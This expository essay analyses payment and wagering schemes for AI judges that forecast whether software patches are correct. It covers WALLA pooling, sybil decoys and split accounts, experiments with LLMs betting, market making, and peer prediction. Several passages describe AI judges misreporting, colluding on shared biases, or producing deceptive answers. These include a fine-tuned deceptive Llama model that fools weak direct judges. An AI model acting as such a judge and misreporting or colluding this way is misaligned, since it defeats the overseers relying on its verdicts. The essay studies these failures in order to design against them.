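Linear pooling has marginalisation consistency, meaning that merging some of the possible outcomes before or after pooling makes no difference. Logarithmic pooling does not, although Luo and colleagues also credit it with this property. Suppose two judges with equal stakes both give a patch a 0.2 chance of being correct. One splits the remaining 0.8 into 0.4 for a crash and 0.4 for wrong output, and the other into 0.7 and 0.1. Logarithmic pooling over the three outcomes gives the patch a 0.215 chance of being correct,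 but merging the two kinds of failure before pooling gives 0.2.

### Disagreement or competence

A wager reflects how much a judge expects to outscore the others, which may differ from how much it will. The difference matters most when a judge treats the others' forecasts as noise. Such a judge, if it believes the probability is *q*, expects a forecast of *p* to score (*p* − *q*)² less than its own. Its expected score advantage under WALLA I is therefore its average squared distance from the other forecasts, weighted by the other judges' stakes.

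Suppose A, B and C know roughly what the others will say, and each works out its best wager while the others' weights stay at 3, 2 and 1. For C, which says 0.3, the calculation is (3 × 0.6² + 2 × 0.3²) / 5 = 0.252. A should stake 0.18 and B 0.09. The outlier stakes most, and linear pooling with these wagers gives 0.56. But the new wagers also change the baselines. If the judges keep adjusting, they settle on the stakes in this table:

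| | Forecast | First wager | Settled wager | If correct | If wrong | What the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.297 | +0.076 | −0.240 | +0.044 |
| Judge B | 0.6 | 0.090 | 0.090 | +0.004 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Judge C | 0.3 | 0.252 | 0.297 | −0.177 | +0.139 | +0.044 |
| Sum | | | | −0.097 | −0.097 | |

The judges with the highest and lowest forecasts end up with equal stakes, and the combined forecast returns to the plain average of 0.60. B earns its small, certain profit because its forecast lies between the other two. Under WALLA II, stakes of 0.36, 0 and 0.36 are stable. B stakes nothing because its forecast matches the average of the other two, and the combined forecast is again 0.60. Wagers like these show which judges disagree with each other, but the team could already see that from the forecasts.

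In a larger panel the effect can be harmful. If nine judges say 0.9 and a tenth says 0.2, and all of them treat the others as noise, the nine settle on wagers of 0.145 each and the tenth on 0.49. The tenth then has 27% of the weight, and the combined forecast is 0.71, compared with a plain average of 0.83. This shift helps if the tenth judge saw the program crash but hurts if it misread the bug report, and the difference shows up only later, in the payments. If patches like this one are correct 90% of the time, the tenth judge loses an average of 0.36 on each, although it expected to gain 0.12.

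A judge is right to treat the other judges' forecasts as noise if it already knows everything they know. If judge C read the same code as A and B and then ran the program, it has nothing to learn from their forecasts, and 0.252 is a fair estimate of its advantage. But C would be wrong to treat their forecasts as noise if it says 0.3 only because seven in ten of this agent's patches fail.

Suppose this uninformed C faces a single rival that gives a probability of 0.9 for a quarter of the patches and 0.1 for the rest. If those forecasts are noise, C expects to outscore the rival by 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12. If the rival has instead read the code and its probabilities are accurate, its expected score is 0.91 on every patch, against an average of 0.79 for C. C's advantage is then −0.12, and it should stake nothing. If C doesn't know whether the rival is informed, it should stake something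 only if noise is more likely.

Luo and colleagues' theorems cover judges that share prior beliefs and judges that don't. In one of their examples, copies of the same model share prior beliefs but receive different documents. A copy without a useful document can recognise that another copy probably has one, so its best wager reflects this. In the other example, different models see the same question but hold their own beliefs, which can be related in any way. Every model may then think itself the best, and under the theorem each should still stake its expected advantage. The wagers track competence only if the judges doubt themselves to the right degree or learn to do so from past payments.

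Miscalibration also distorts the wager. Luo and colleagues note that overconfident models may stake too much. Suppose 70% of the patches to which judge A gives 0.9 are correct, and its baseline is 0.73 as before. Its true advantage is 0.7 × 0.26 − 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.02, but it stakes 0.18 and loses 0.013 per patch on average. If it gave these patches 0.7 and staked 0.06, it would make a small profit.

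### Buying influence and entering twice

The theorems also assume that a judge cares only about its payment from this account. A company that wants its judge to have more influence can stake more than the best wager. An excess of *x* costs *cx*² in expected payment, so a small excess costs little. If A raises its stake from 0.18 to 0.28 while B and C stake 0.09 and 0.252, it gives up 0.005 per patch, and its weight rises from 34% to 45%. Doubling the best wager costs a judge exactly its expected profit. A larger *c* makes this influence cheaper because it shrinks the profit that the judge puts at risk. The operator can make influence more expensive by paying out more per point of score, but this raises its own possible loss in proportion.

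One operator can also run several judges. Suppose an operator runs the only two judges and believes a patch has a 0.5 chance of being correct. It reports 0.5 with the first judge. With the second, a decoy, it reports certainty and stakes a negligible amount. Under both WALLA I and WALLA II, the decoy's score is the first judge's entire baseline, and the operator expects that score to be 0.5. It expects the first judge to score 0.75, so that judge stakes the difference, 0.25, for an expected profit of 0.25²/2, or about 0.031. The decoy loses almost nothing, and the profit comes from the sponsor's subsidy.

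An operator that knows the answer can collect more, the full 0.5, by having the decoy state the opposite with certainty. Under WALLA I, an operator that knows nothing can secure the 0.031 with two decoys, one stating each outcome with certainty.

The main text of Luo and colleagues' paper contains no proof of resistance to such schemes, and the older definitions of sybilproofness would only partly cover them. The definition in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* allows one participant's accounts to report different forecasts, but their stakes must add up to what the participant would have staked through a single account. The stricter definition in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) requires profits to stay the same when participants merge accounts, create fake ones or shift stakes between them, but it applies only to accounts that report identical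 forecasts.

Other participants' wagers quickly make the decoy useless. Once someone else has staked a real amount, a decoy with a negligible stake has negligible weight in the baseline, and a larger stake on a bad forecast costs money. Suppose an independent judge also reports 0.5 under WALLA I. If that judge stakes 0.01, the operator's best expected profit falls from 0.031 to about 0.010. If the judge stakes more than about 0.03, the operator no longer gains anything from the decoy. The team could provide this protection itself by entering its own judge with a fixed stake.

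Large outside wagers, however, make it more profitable to enter the same forecast through several accounts. The charge grows with the square of each account's stake, so splitting a stake between two accounts reduces the total charge. If B and C stake 2 and 1, judge A expects to gain 0.016 from one account. With two accounts that both report 0.9 and stake 0.162 each, it expects to gain 0.029, and its weight in the combined forecast rises from 6% to 10%. With ten accounts that stake about 0.104 each, it expects to gain about 0.089 and holds 26% of the weight. Splitting a stake had no effect under weighted-score wagering. A team that uses WALLA with outside judges therefore has to know which accounts belong to the same company, or charge each company on the sum of its stakes.

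## What language models did when they wagered

The theorems on wagering identify the forecast and stake that earn a judge the most in expectation. They predict a judge's behaviour only if something adjusts that behaviour to raise the judge's earnings. The training algorithm does this for a network trained on past payments. The company that receives the money can do it for a commercial judge by recalibrating the model, changing its stakes or withdrawing it. A model that is only told in its prompt that it is betting receives nothing, and may or may not act as if it were paid.

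Experiments so far have used trained networks and prompted models. Luo and colleagues did not pay any companies, but the payments they report for trained networks show what an operator would have had an incentive to do if it had been paid.

### Learning how much to stake

Luo and colleagues left the language models unchanged and gave each one a small network that chooses its wager. This network takes as input the model's last-layer hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes from the question before it answers. The forecast comes directly from the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers.

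A wager network can learn from its own payments alone. The payment is the wager times the judge's realised advantage, minus the charge for staking, so the advantage equals

payment / wager + *c* × wager.

Judge A, for example, staked 0.18 and gained 0.0306 when the patch was correct. Dividing the gain by the stake gives 0.17, and adding 0.09 gives 0.26, the difference between A's score of 0.99 and its baseline of 0.73. Judges don't need to see each other's hidden states, forecasts or wagers. The formula requires a positive wager, so a judge that stakes nothing stops learning.

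The network uses the advantage to compute the wager that would have been best in hindsight, and training moves its output towards that wager. All the networks train at the same time, so the wagers each one competes against keep changing. Luo and colleagues then tested the networks on new questions without further training and repeated the experiments five times.

The participants were four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024 and much weaker than current models. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are general-purpose models, while Aloe and BioMistral specialise in medicine. Nearly all the questions had known answers, as exam questions do, so the results provide little evidence about judging open-ended work such as an essay or a software design. The method also needs a lot of data. Luo and colleagues trained on 80% of each main dataset, or about 146,000 questions for the medical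 exams, and few software teams have that many patches with known outcomes.

The experiments tested whether a network can learn to recognize when its model has an advantage. They could not test whether payments keep judges honest, because the forecasts stayed fixed.

### When one copy has the evidence

In the simplest test, all the judges were copies of Aloe, and the questions came from PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. For each question, one randomly chosen copy received the abstract of the relevant paper. Aloe answers 87.6% of the questions correctly with the abstract and 63.1% without it.

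The plain average of the forecasts was right 71.7% of the time with four copies and 66.2% with twelve, because the uninformed copies increasingly outweighed the informed one. WALLA I was right 87.0% of the time with four copies and 87.1% with eight, almost as often as a copy with the abstract. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" question, shows the same pattern up to twelve copies. For WALLA I it was 0.81 with four copies, 0.84 with eight and 0.82 with twelve, while for the plain average it fell from 0.70 to 0.63.

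Weighting the copies by confidence would also have helped on PubMedQA, since a model usually becomes more confident after reading the right abstract. Luo and colleagues therefore built a synthetic dataset, BayesX, in which evidence makes a model less confident. Each question starts from a prior probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and one copy of Gemma 2 also receives a warning signal that can move the correct probability towards 0.5. SelfCertainty, which weights models by how far their forecasts lie from an even split, always gave this informed copy the lowest weight, while the wager networks always gave it the highest stake. A code reviewer that runs a patch and gets an ambiguous result could likewise know more than the other reviewers but be less sure.

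This is the best evidence that learned wagers can do something stated confidence cannot. But the combined forecast got worse as the pool grew. On BayesX, it missed the correct probability by an average of 0.09 with four copies and 0.24 with twelve, although the informed copy alone missed by only 0.10. Stacking, a central network that reads every model's hidden state and sets all the weights, missed by 0.06 with four copies and 0.08 with twelve.

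The uninformed copies probably cause this by staking small amounts that add up. If the informed copy stakes 0.30 and every other copy stakes 0.02, the informed copy has 83% of the weight in a pool of four but only 58% in a pool of twelve. The wager networks end in a sigmoid, a function that never returns exactly zero, so every copy always stakes something.

On PubMedQA the same dilution is harder to see, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 the forecast falls. But the combined forecast's average shortfall against the best single forecast on each question more than doubled there too, from 5.2 to 12.1 on the paper's scale. A team that merges every patch above 0.5 might not notice the dilution, while one that merges only above 0.9 would send back patches that the informed judge had rightly approved.

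### Four models with different strengths

Luo and colleagues also let the four different models bet against one another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the PubMedQA tests, one model received the relevant abstract, and in the test shown in the last column, another model also received an irrelevant one. The PackLLM method gives more weight to models that assign a higher probability to their input text.

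| | Medical exams (MedMCQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) | School science (ARC) | PubMedQA, relevant abstract | PubMedQA, relevant and irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 | | |
| Plain average | 76.5 | 85.2 | 87.4 | 76.5 | 74.6 |
| SelfCertainty | 74.4 | 86.6 | 89.2 | 77.3 | 71.4 |
| PackLLM | 79.0 | 84.9 | 86.3 | 83.6 | 77.0 |
| WALLA I | 81.2 | 86.8 | 89.9 | 82.1 | 81.2 |
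| WALLA I, calibrated models | 82.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
| Stacking | 82.7 | 87.1 | 90.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 |

On the medical exams, WALLA beat the best single model, Aloe, by 1.4 percentage points. On general knowledge and school science, it did no better than Gemma 2 alone. But Gemma 2 answered only 62.9% of the medical questions correctly, so a team that relied on one model would have to know which model suits each subject. WALLA came close to the best model or beat it on all three tests without that information.

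Most of WALLA's gain over the plain average seems to come from giving weak models less weight. With only Llama 3.1 and Aloe, two models of similar strength, WALLA beat the plain average by just 0.1 to 0.3 points. A panel of equally good judges might therefore gain little unless some have evidence the others lack.

Luo and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the models' weights and their scores on each question. On the medical exams, after they removed the questions that every model answered correctly, the correlation was 0.29 for WALLA and 0.20 for SelfCertainty. With those questions included, SelfCertainty looks better, at 0.44 compared with 0.24 for WALLA, but that comparison is misleading because the most confident model automatically has the best Brier score when every model is right.

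The setup with irrelevant abstracts is closer to code review, where a judge may run the wrong test or misread a log. PackLLM did slightly better than WALLA when the only abstract was relevant, but when a second model received an irrelevant one, PackLLM lost 6.6 points and WALLA lost 1.0. WALLA's networks had evidently learned to distinguish useful context from irrelevant context.

Luo and colleagues then calibrated each model's confidence using the known answers, which raised accuracy on PubMedQA by a further 4.1 points with the relevant abstract alone and by 6.0 with both. Accuracy fell slightly on school science, which the networks had not trained on. The calibrated version beats stacking in three of the five columns, but the comparison is uneven because stacking apparently used the uncalibrated models. Calibrating the individual models also made the combined forecast less well calibrated.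 Its calibration error on general knowledge rose from 3.3 to 8.2 percentage points, probably because an average of well-calibrated forecasts is usually underconfident. A team that needs accurate probabilities would have to calibrate the combined forecast as well.

### Why the networks stake too much

Another likely cause of overstaking is the networks' training target. This target is the best wager in hindsight, which is the realised advantage divided by 2*c*, or zero if the advantage was negative. Suppose a judge's advantage is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, and nothing in its hidden state indicates which. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should stake nothing. With *c* = 1/2, the targets are 0.5 and 0, and a network that minimises the squared error learns their average, 0.25. Its wins and losses then cancel out on average, but it still pays the charge of ½ × 0.25², or about 0.031,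 per question.

The error comes from replacing the negative targets with zero before averaging. Luo and colleagues describe a different objective when they introduce the method, which is to maximise the average payment directly. For a realised advantage *a* and a wager *w*, the negative of the payment can be rewritten as

*c* (*w* − *a* / (2*c*))² − *a*² / (4*c*).

The wager appears only in the first term, so maximising the payment means minimising the squared error while keeping the negative targets. In the example, the targets would be 0.5 and −0.5, and the network would learn to stake as close to zero as it can.

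In the experiments, however, Luo and colleagues trained on the clipped targets. They note in a footnote that these push wagers towards zero less aggressively, "thereby encouraging continued participation". But clipping changes the final wager as well as the speed of reaching it. A judge ends up staking too much when its advantage is sometimes positive and sometimes negative and it cannot predict which.

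The bias is largest, relative to the right wager, for judges that add no information. In the earlier example where an uninformed judge C faces one well-informed rival, C's expected advantage is −0.12, so it should stake nothing. But C outscores the rival on the one patch in ten where the outcome goes against the rival's forecast, so its clipped targets average 0.042. The rival's average 0.162 instead of the correct 0.12. C therefore holds 21% of the weight when it should hold none, and loses about 0.006 per patch.

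### What a paid operator would have done

Luo and colleagues report the average wager and payment per question for each of the four uncalibrated models:

| | Wager, medical exams | Payment, medical exams | Wager, general knowledge | Payment, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.059 | −0.0093 | 0.163 | −0.0052 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.059 | +0.0023 | 0.086 | −0.0030 |
| Aloe | 0.110 | +0.0026 | 0.080 | −0.0045 |
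| BioMistral | 0.030 | −0.0054 | 0.048 | −0.0069 |

On general knowledge questions, all four models lost money on average, although the 95% confidence intervals for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 include zero. A network that had found its best wagers would not lose on average, because it could always stake almost nothing. The charge for staking accounts for the whole loss, since the models lost 0.020 per question between them and the charge on wagers of this average size is at least 0.021.

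The clipped targets would produce losses like these, but so could poor calibration or the rivals' constantly changing wagers. Training a second set of networks on the payments themselves would show how much each contributes.

A company running one of these models for profit would not have accepted the losses. The simplest response would be to withdraw the model, but if all four companies did that, the team would have no forecast. A company could instead retrain its wager network with the negative targets included. It would need to know only its own payments to do this, so the problem looks fixable without changing the payment rule.

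Luo and colleagues argue that companies would have a reason to calibrate their models. When they calibrated Gemma 2 and no other model, its loss on the medical exams fell from 0.0093 to 0.0045 per question, and its average wager fell from 0.059 to 0.051. On general knowledge its loss fell from 0.0052 to 0.0028, but the uncertainty is larger than the change. So calibration helps a model that keeps betting, but on the medical exams Gemma 2 would still have done better by not betting.

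The method also requires access to hidden states, so only the developer of a proprietary model could train such a network for it. As a next step, Luo and colleagues suggest asking proprietary models to estimate their own advantage from past results shown in the prompt. Whether this would work depends on how models respond to bets that are only described to them.

### Betting with play money

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) ran a small preregistered pilot of such bets. Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predicted whether each of six other models would correctly answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. The predictors saw short descriptions of the six models but not their names. In the control runs, they only predicted success or failure. In the betting runs, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction, at even odds,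 from a starting balance of 1,000,000. After each round of 25 questions, they saw the results and, in the betting runs, their new balance. Each predictor completed three runs per condition, which gave 5,400 predictions per condition across the three predictors.

The bettors were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% in the control runs. With only nine runs per condition, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (*p* = .089). The bettors improved faster, gaining 12.0 points between the first and last rounds, compared with 2.9 for the control runs (*p* = .011). But almost half of the difference in gains comes from the bettors' lower starting accuracy, which was 75.3% compared with 79.4%.

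*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) raises the question of whether the incentive behind any such gain made the model more capable or only shifted its threshold for choosing one answer over the other. Todasco's results look more like a shifted threshold. Two of the six models answered only 22% and 38% of the questions correctly. For these two, 48% of the predictions in the control runs were of success, compared with 31% in the betting runs. Betting made no difference to accuracy for the three newest models, which were nearly always right.

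Todasco considers the sizes of the bets more important than the accuracy. Bets of up to 1,000 units were right 74% of the time, bets of 1,001 to 10,000 units 76%, and bets of 10,001 to 40,000 units 89%. Of the 170 bets above 40,000 units, 168 (99%) were right. A plain yes or no doesn't give this information about confidence.

The rules of the game may explain part of this pattern. The total staked in a round could not exceed the current balance, and the average balance grew from 1.0 million units at the start to 4.3 million before the last round. The models could therefore place larger bets as the predictions improved. Even if every bet within a round had been the same size, larger bets would have been right more often across the whole run.

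A coarse rule could also produce the 99%. The three strongest of the six models answered 98.5% to 100% of the questions with numerical answers correctly, so a bettor that saved its largest stakes for those models and those questions would be right 99% of the time without any insight into a particular question. Always betting on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the bettors were right overall. A team reviewing patches could get this kind of knowledge from a table of past results, so it needs stakes that depend on what a judge found in the specific patch.

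The pilot also had no condition in which the models stated a probability, so it does not show whether stakes measure confidence better or worse than stated percentages.

### Whether models act like risk-neutral bettors

The payoffs in Todasco's game gave the models no reason to vary their stakes by degrees. At even odds, a bettor that believes it is right with probability *p* expects to gain 2*p* − 1 per unit staked, however much it stakes. A risk-neutral bettor would therefore put the maximum on the predictions it was most confident in until its balance ran out, and the minimum on the rest. The balances in the nine runs would have covered more than 800 bets of 100,000 units. The models placed only 170 bets of 40,000 units or more, so they either avoided risk or followed some pattern of how bettors behave.

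Newer models may bet differently. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at a sure amount of 7.57 tokens, which means it would give up almost a quarter of the expected value to avoid the risk. GPT-5.6's indifference point was 9.49 tokens, which the paper counts as risk-neutral. The answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed when the researchers reworded the question. Claude Opus 5 was more averse to risk, and its indifference point moved by up to 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all.

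These results partly support the theorems' assumption that judges are risk-neutral. However, they come from hypothetical gambles with stated odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers to lottery questions may not predict what it does as an agent. If the answers are predictive, many current models would give less informative stakes in Todasco's game than his models did, because a strict maximiser of expected value would stake all or nothing. Under WALLA's payment rule, the same maximiser would stake an amount proportional to its expected advantage. An operator that wants graded stakes from current models should therefore use a payment rule under which graded stakes maximise expected value.

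A betting mechanism should also check that no model stakes more than its balance, as a model did by a small amount in three of Todasco's nine betting runs. Kimi K2, which he had planned to use, never completed a betting run.

### What a promised reward changes

A reward that exists only in a prompt seems to have little effect on a judge's effort, even though payment is meant to make it worthwhile to do extra work, such as running the program instead of only reading the code.

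Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and obtained consistent rankings. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. A panel of AI judges compared the work without being told about the promises. Work done for a model's highly ranked outcomes beat work done for its low-ranked ones in 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance.

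The tasks did leave room for better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to the model to do its best, its work won 76.8% of the time. When they told a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled", its work won 61.2% of the time. *Artificial Effort* (2026) compared accuracy with and without a promised payment across a range of models and tasks, and concluded that incentive language is "inert" when the participant is a language model.

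Describing payoffs in a prompt can still change what models report, as it did when the agents of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues competed for places. A model can work out from the payoffs which number to report. The payoffs may not make it work harder, though, because it may already be doing what it would do for any request of that kind. If a team wants judge C to run the program, telling it to do so is probably more effective than offering a larger imaginary prize.

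### Trading with arguments

Other experiments borrow the idea of a market but don't ask models to choose stakes. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed the basic design in a 2020 post, *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what a human will conclude about a question after hearing all the arguments. A second model is rewarded in training for producing arguments that change that prediction. Training should end with a prediction that no further argument can change, because the first model has already taken every argument into account.

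Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simpler version, though they credit the post to Cameron Holmes. One language model plays both market maker and trader. As market maker, it judges a claim, explains its reasoning and gives a probability. As trader, it writes the argument it expects to move that probability the most. The market maker then judges the claim again after seeing all the trader's arguments so far. The exchange ends after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another.

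The final judgement was more accurate than the first in most cases. The Qwen 3 models' average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on each of five tests of factual, everyday and moral judgement. The largest single gain was 20 points, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about justice. The GPT models gained 1 to 3 points on four tests and lost 1 point on the fifth. The open model gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy on four of the five tests.

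The procedure includes no payments or training, so neither the trader nor the market maker had anything at stake. The trader tries to move the probability only because it is instructed to. It has no reason to prefer true arguments to false ones, and Gho and colleagues acknowledge that it may produce deceptive ones. In Hubinger's proposal, training gives the market maker a reason to discount misleading arguments if it expects the human to see through them eventually. A prompted market maker doesn't get this training, so it can rely only on the judgement it already has.

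The baseline also makes the gains hard to interpret, because the first judgement comes from one answer while the final one can follow nine rounds of criticism. The market maker might have improved as much by reviewing its own answer nine times, so a fair test would give it the same number of attempts without a trader. The stopping rule is also loose, since probabilities of 0.42, 0.55 and 0.60 count as settled even though the verdict changed from no to yes.

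### Markets with several traders

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents traded in an actual market, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model. Each agent started with $100 and kept its winnings over 50 questions, so accurate agents gained influence. A formula turned their stated confidence into bets. If an agent was 80% confident in an answer that the market priced at 60%, it spent the difference, 20% of its wealth, on that answer. Because the formula set the stakes, the experiment tests whether such a market produces good forecasts but doesn't show how models choose stakes.

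The agents tended to be right or wrong together. If their errors had been independent, an average error rate of 44% would have made all ten wrong on fewer than one question in 3,000. Instead, the most common results were all ten right or all ten wrong. Moving wealth between agents that make the same mistakes changes little, so shared errors limit this market much as they limited Kohli's voting panel.

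Traders with different information have more to gain from a market. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), each agent received a private signal and could learn about the others' signals only by watching the price. The signals were arranged in four ways, from easy to very hard. The typical market combined the information well in the easy arrangements and did worse in the harder ones, where an agent has to reason about what the others have inferred from one another's trades. The agents struggled beyond about two steps of this reasoning, roughly the limit that earlier experiments had found for people. Letting them talk, changing the length of the market and prompting them to think strategically did not help.

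Three months later, the researchers repeated the markets with the most capable models then available. These models combined the information more often in the three easier arrangements but not in the hardest one. There, the earlier markets had often been confidently wrong, while the new ones tended to stay near 0.5. That is an improvement for a team deciding whether to merge a patch, because a forecast near 0.5 is a reason to look for more evidence first.

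## Paying judges when the right answer is seldom or never known

### Checking a random sample

The payment rules described so far use an outcome for every patch. Suppose the team has no hidden tests, and a senior engineer has time to check only one patch in twenty. The team can keep its payment rule if it picks the patches to check at random and multiplies every payment on a checked patch by 20. If it checks a fraction *a* of the patches and pays nothing on the rest, a judge's expected payment is

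*a* × (payment / *a*) + (1 − *a*) × 0 = payment,

the same as if the engineer checked everything. A risk-neutral judge therefore has the same best forecast, the same best wager and the same reason to run the program.

Take judge A under WALLA, with its wager of 0.18 on a forecast of 0.9, and suppose that it meets many such patches and that its forecasts are accurate:

| | Engineer checks every patch | Engineer checks 5% of patches |
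|---|---|---|
| Gain on a checked patch that is correct | 0.031 | 0.612 |
| Loss on a checked patch that is wrong | 0.113 | 2.268 |
| Expected profit per patch | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Standard deviation per patch | 0.043 | 0.206 |
| Chance of an overall loss after 100 patches | below 0.1% | 19% |

A company that sells A's services now has almost a one in five chance of losing money over 100 patches, even though A is a good judge. The company also needs more capital, because the most A can lose on a patch rises from 0.20 to 3.9, and the operator has to hold a deposit of that size until it has drawn the sample.

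A smaller deposit would weaken A's incentive to be honest as well as the operator's finances. If the operator can collect no more than 2 from A, an honest forecast of 0.9 earns A an expected 0.351 per checked patch, while a forecast of 1 earns 0.383. Claiming certainty earns more because A never pays more than 2, however wrong its forecast is.

The draw has to come after the judges report, or they will work only on the patches that were drawn. It also has to include rejected patches. Suppose the team pays each judge its Brier score but checks only patches that it merged. A judge that believes 0.3 expects 0.79 if the engineer checks the patch and nothing if the team rejects it, so it has a reason to report more than 0.3. The team can remove this incentive by also checking, say, one rejected patch in a hundred and multiplying those payments by 100.

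### Paying for agreement

Sampling doesn't help if nobody can establish the answer even once, as with whether a patch will be easy to maintain. The team can then only compare the judges' reports with one another.

Suppose 90% of patches are good, and two judges independently reach the right verdict on 80% of patches, good or bad. If both report honestly, they both say "pass" on 58% of patches, both say "fail" on 10% and disagree on 32%. A rule that pays each judge $1 for a matching verdict gives them an average of $0.68 per patch. If both always say "pass", they earn $1 every time without checking the patches. Even if one judge always reports honestly, the other earns more on average by saying "pass" when it finds a fault, because the honest judge will pass that patch 62% of the time.

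Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction as a remedy in 2005. The operator, who knows how the judges' findings are related, turns each verdict into a forecast of the other judge's verdict and pays for that forecast by a proper scoring rule. In the example, "pass" becomes a forecast of 0.78 that the other judge will say "pass", and "fail" becomes a forecast of 0.62. When a judge has found a fault, the probability that the other will say "pass" is 0.62, so saying "pass" lowers the judge's expected payment under the Brier score by (0.78 − 0.62)², or about 0.03.

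Honest reporting is now an equilibrium, meaning that no judge gains by changing its behaviour if the others don't change theirs. That is weaker than dominance, and there are other equilibria. Two judges that always say "pass" still earn 0.95 each, while two honest judges earn 0.81 each.

Multi-task versions, which date back to Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), remove the reward for always giving the same answer by comparing reports across patches. A judge earns 1 if its verdict matches the other judge's on the same patch, and loses 1 if its verdict on one patch matches the other's on a different patch. Two judges that always say "pass" match in both comparisons and earn nothing. Honest judges match 68% of the time on the same patch and 61.5% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.065 on average. A judge that found a fault expects to gain 0.125 by reporting it and to lose 0.125 by hiding it.

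The payment still rewards agreement based on anything both judges can see, whether or not it bears on quality. Suppose half of all patches are longer than 100 lines, and both judges fail exactly those. Their verdicts always match when they judge the same patch and match half the time when they judge different ones, so each earns 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, nearly eight times the honest payment. People would have to arrange such a scheme, but language models with similar training may do the same unprompted because they may share a bias against long patches.

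### When the peers are language models

The examples above assume that judges err independently, but the three models that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim compared had an error correlation of 0.56. Peer prediction pays judges for shared errors as well as shared insights because it cannot distinguish between them.

Shared habits also penalise the best-informed judge. Suppose judge C reads the code, finds it clean, then runs the program and sees it crash on an empty file. C expects A and B, which only read code, to say "pass". "Fail" would predict their verdicts poorly, so C earns more under both the 2005 rule and the multi-task rule by reporting what a code reader would say.

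A design for language models by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, could reduce this problem because it uses written answers instead of bare verdicts. A third model, called the expert, states how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with sight of another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert saw earns

ln(probability with its answer) − ln(probability without it).

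If an answer raises the expert's probability from 0.26 to 0.38, its author earns about 0.38. The expert earns a logarithmic score for its predictions. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed participant can help the expert predict the mistakes of less informed ones. For example, Judge C could write that the code looks clean but crashes on an empty file, and the expert might infer that someone who only reads the code would pass it. This works only if the expert can draw that inference.

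In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction scores to rank answers from four copies of the model, one of which was told to deceive, and trained on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

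They also tested how well the scores separate honest from deceptive answers by the same model. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times, and it improved as the gap grew. A persuasive lie can fool a weak judge that grades answers directly, whereas peer prediction only requires a weak expert to notice which answers go together.

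Honest answers predicted one another in the training experiment partly because three of the four copies were honest. If most participants made the same mistake, their answers would predict one another just as well. The theorems concern a single participant that deviates while the rest are honest, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. The theorems define an honest answer as the one the participant privately holds, so a sincere error shared by every model still counts as honest.

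The basic theorem also assumes that all participants and experts start from the same prior beliefs. Qiu and colleagues relax this for large pools whose members' priors are independent draws from one population. For yes-or-no verdicts, suppose that neither learning another participant's answer nor switching to another member's prior changes any probability by more than a factor of 2.7. Their formula then requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Much smaller pools may be enough in practice, since the experiments worked with far fewer members. But a team could not meet the formula's requirement by running many copies of a few models, because the copies' priors would not be independent draws.

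### A market that settles on its last forecast

Standard peer prediction collects reports but leaves the team to combine them. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that combines them as it runs. Judges forecast one at a time, and each sees all earlier forecasts before giving its own. After each forecast, the market stops with a small probability α. When it stops, the last forecast is used in place of the missing outcome.

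If a judge moves the forecast from *p₀* to *p*, and the last forecast is *r*, the judge receives

*r* ln(*p* / *p₀*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p₀*)).

This is the payment of a logarithmic market scoring rule, averaged over the two outcomes using the last forecast as the probability. A judge that moves the forecast from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.19 if the market ends at 0.9 and loses 0.20 if it ends at 0.5. If the market opens at 0.5, these payments cost the sponsor at most 0.69 in total, however many judges take part. The last *k* judges receive a flat fee instead, because too few judges follow them.

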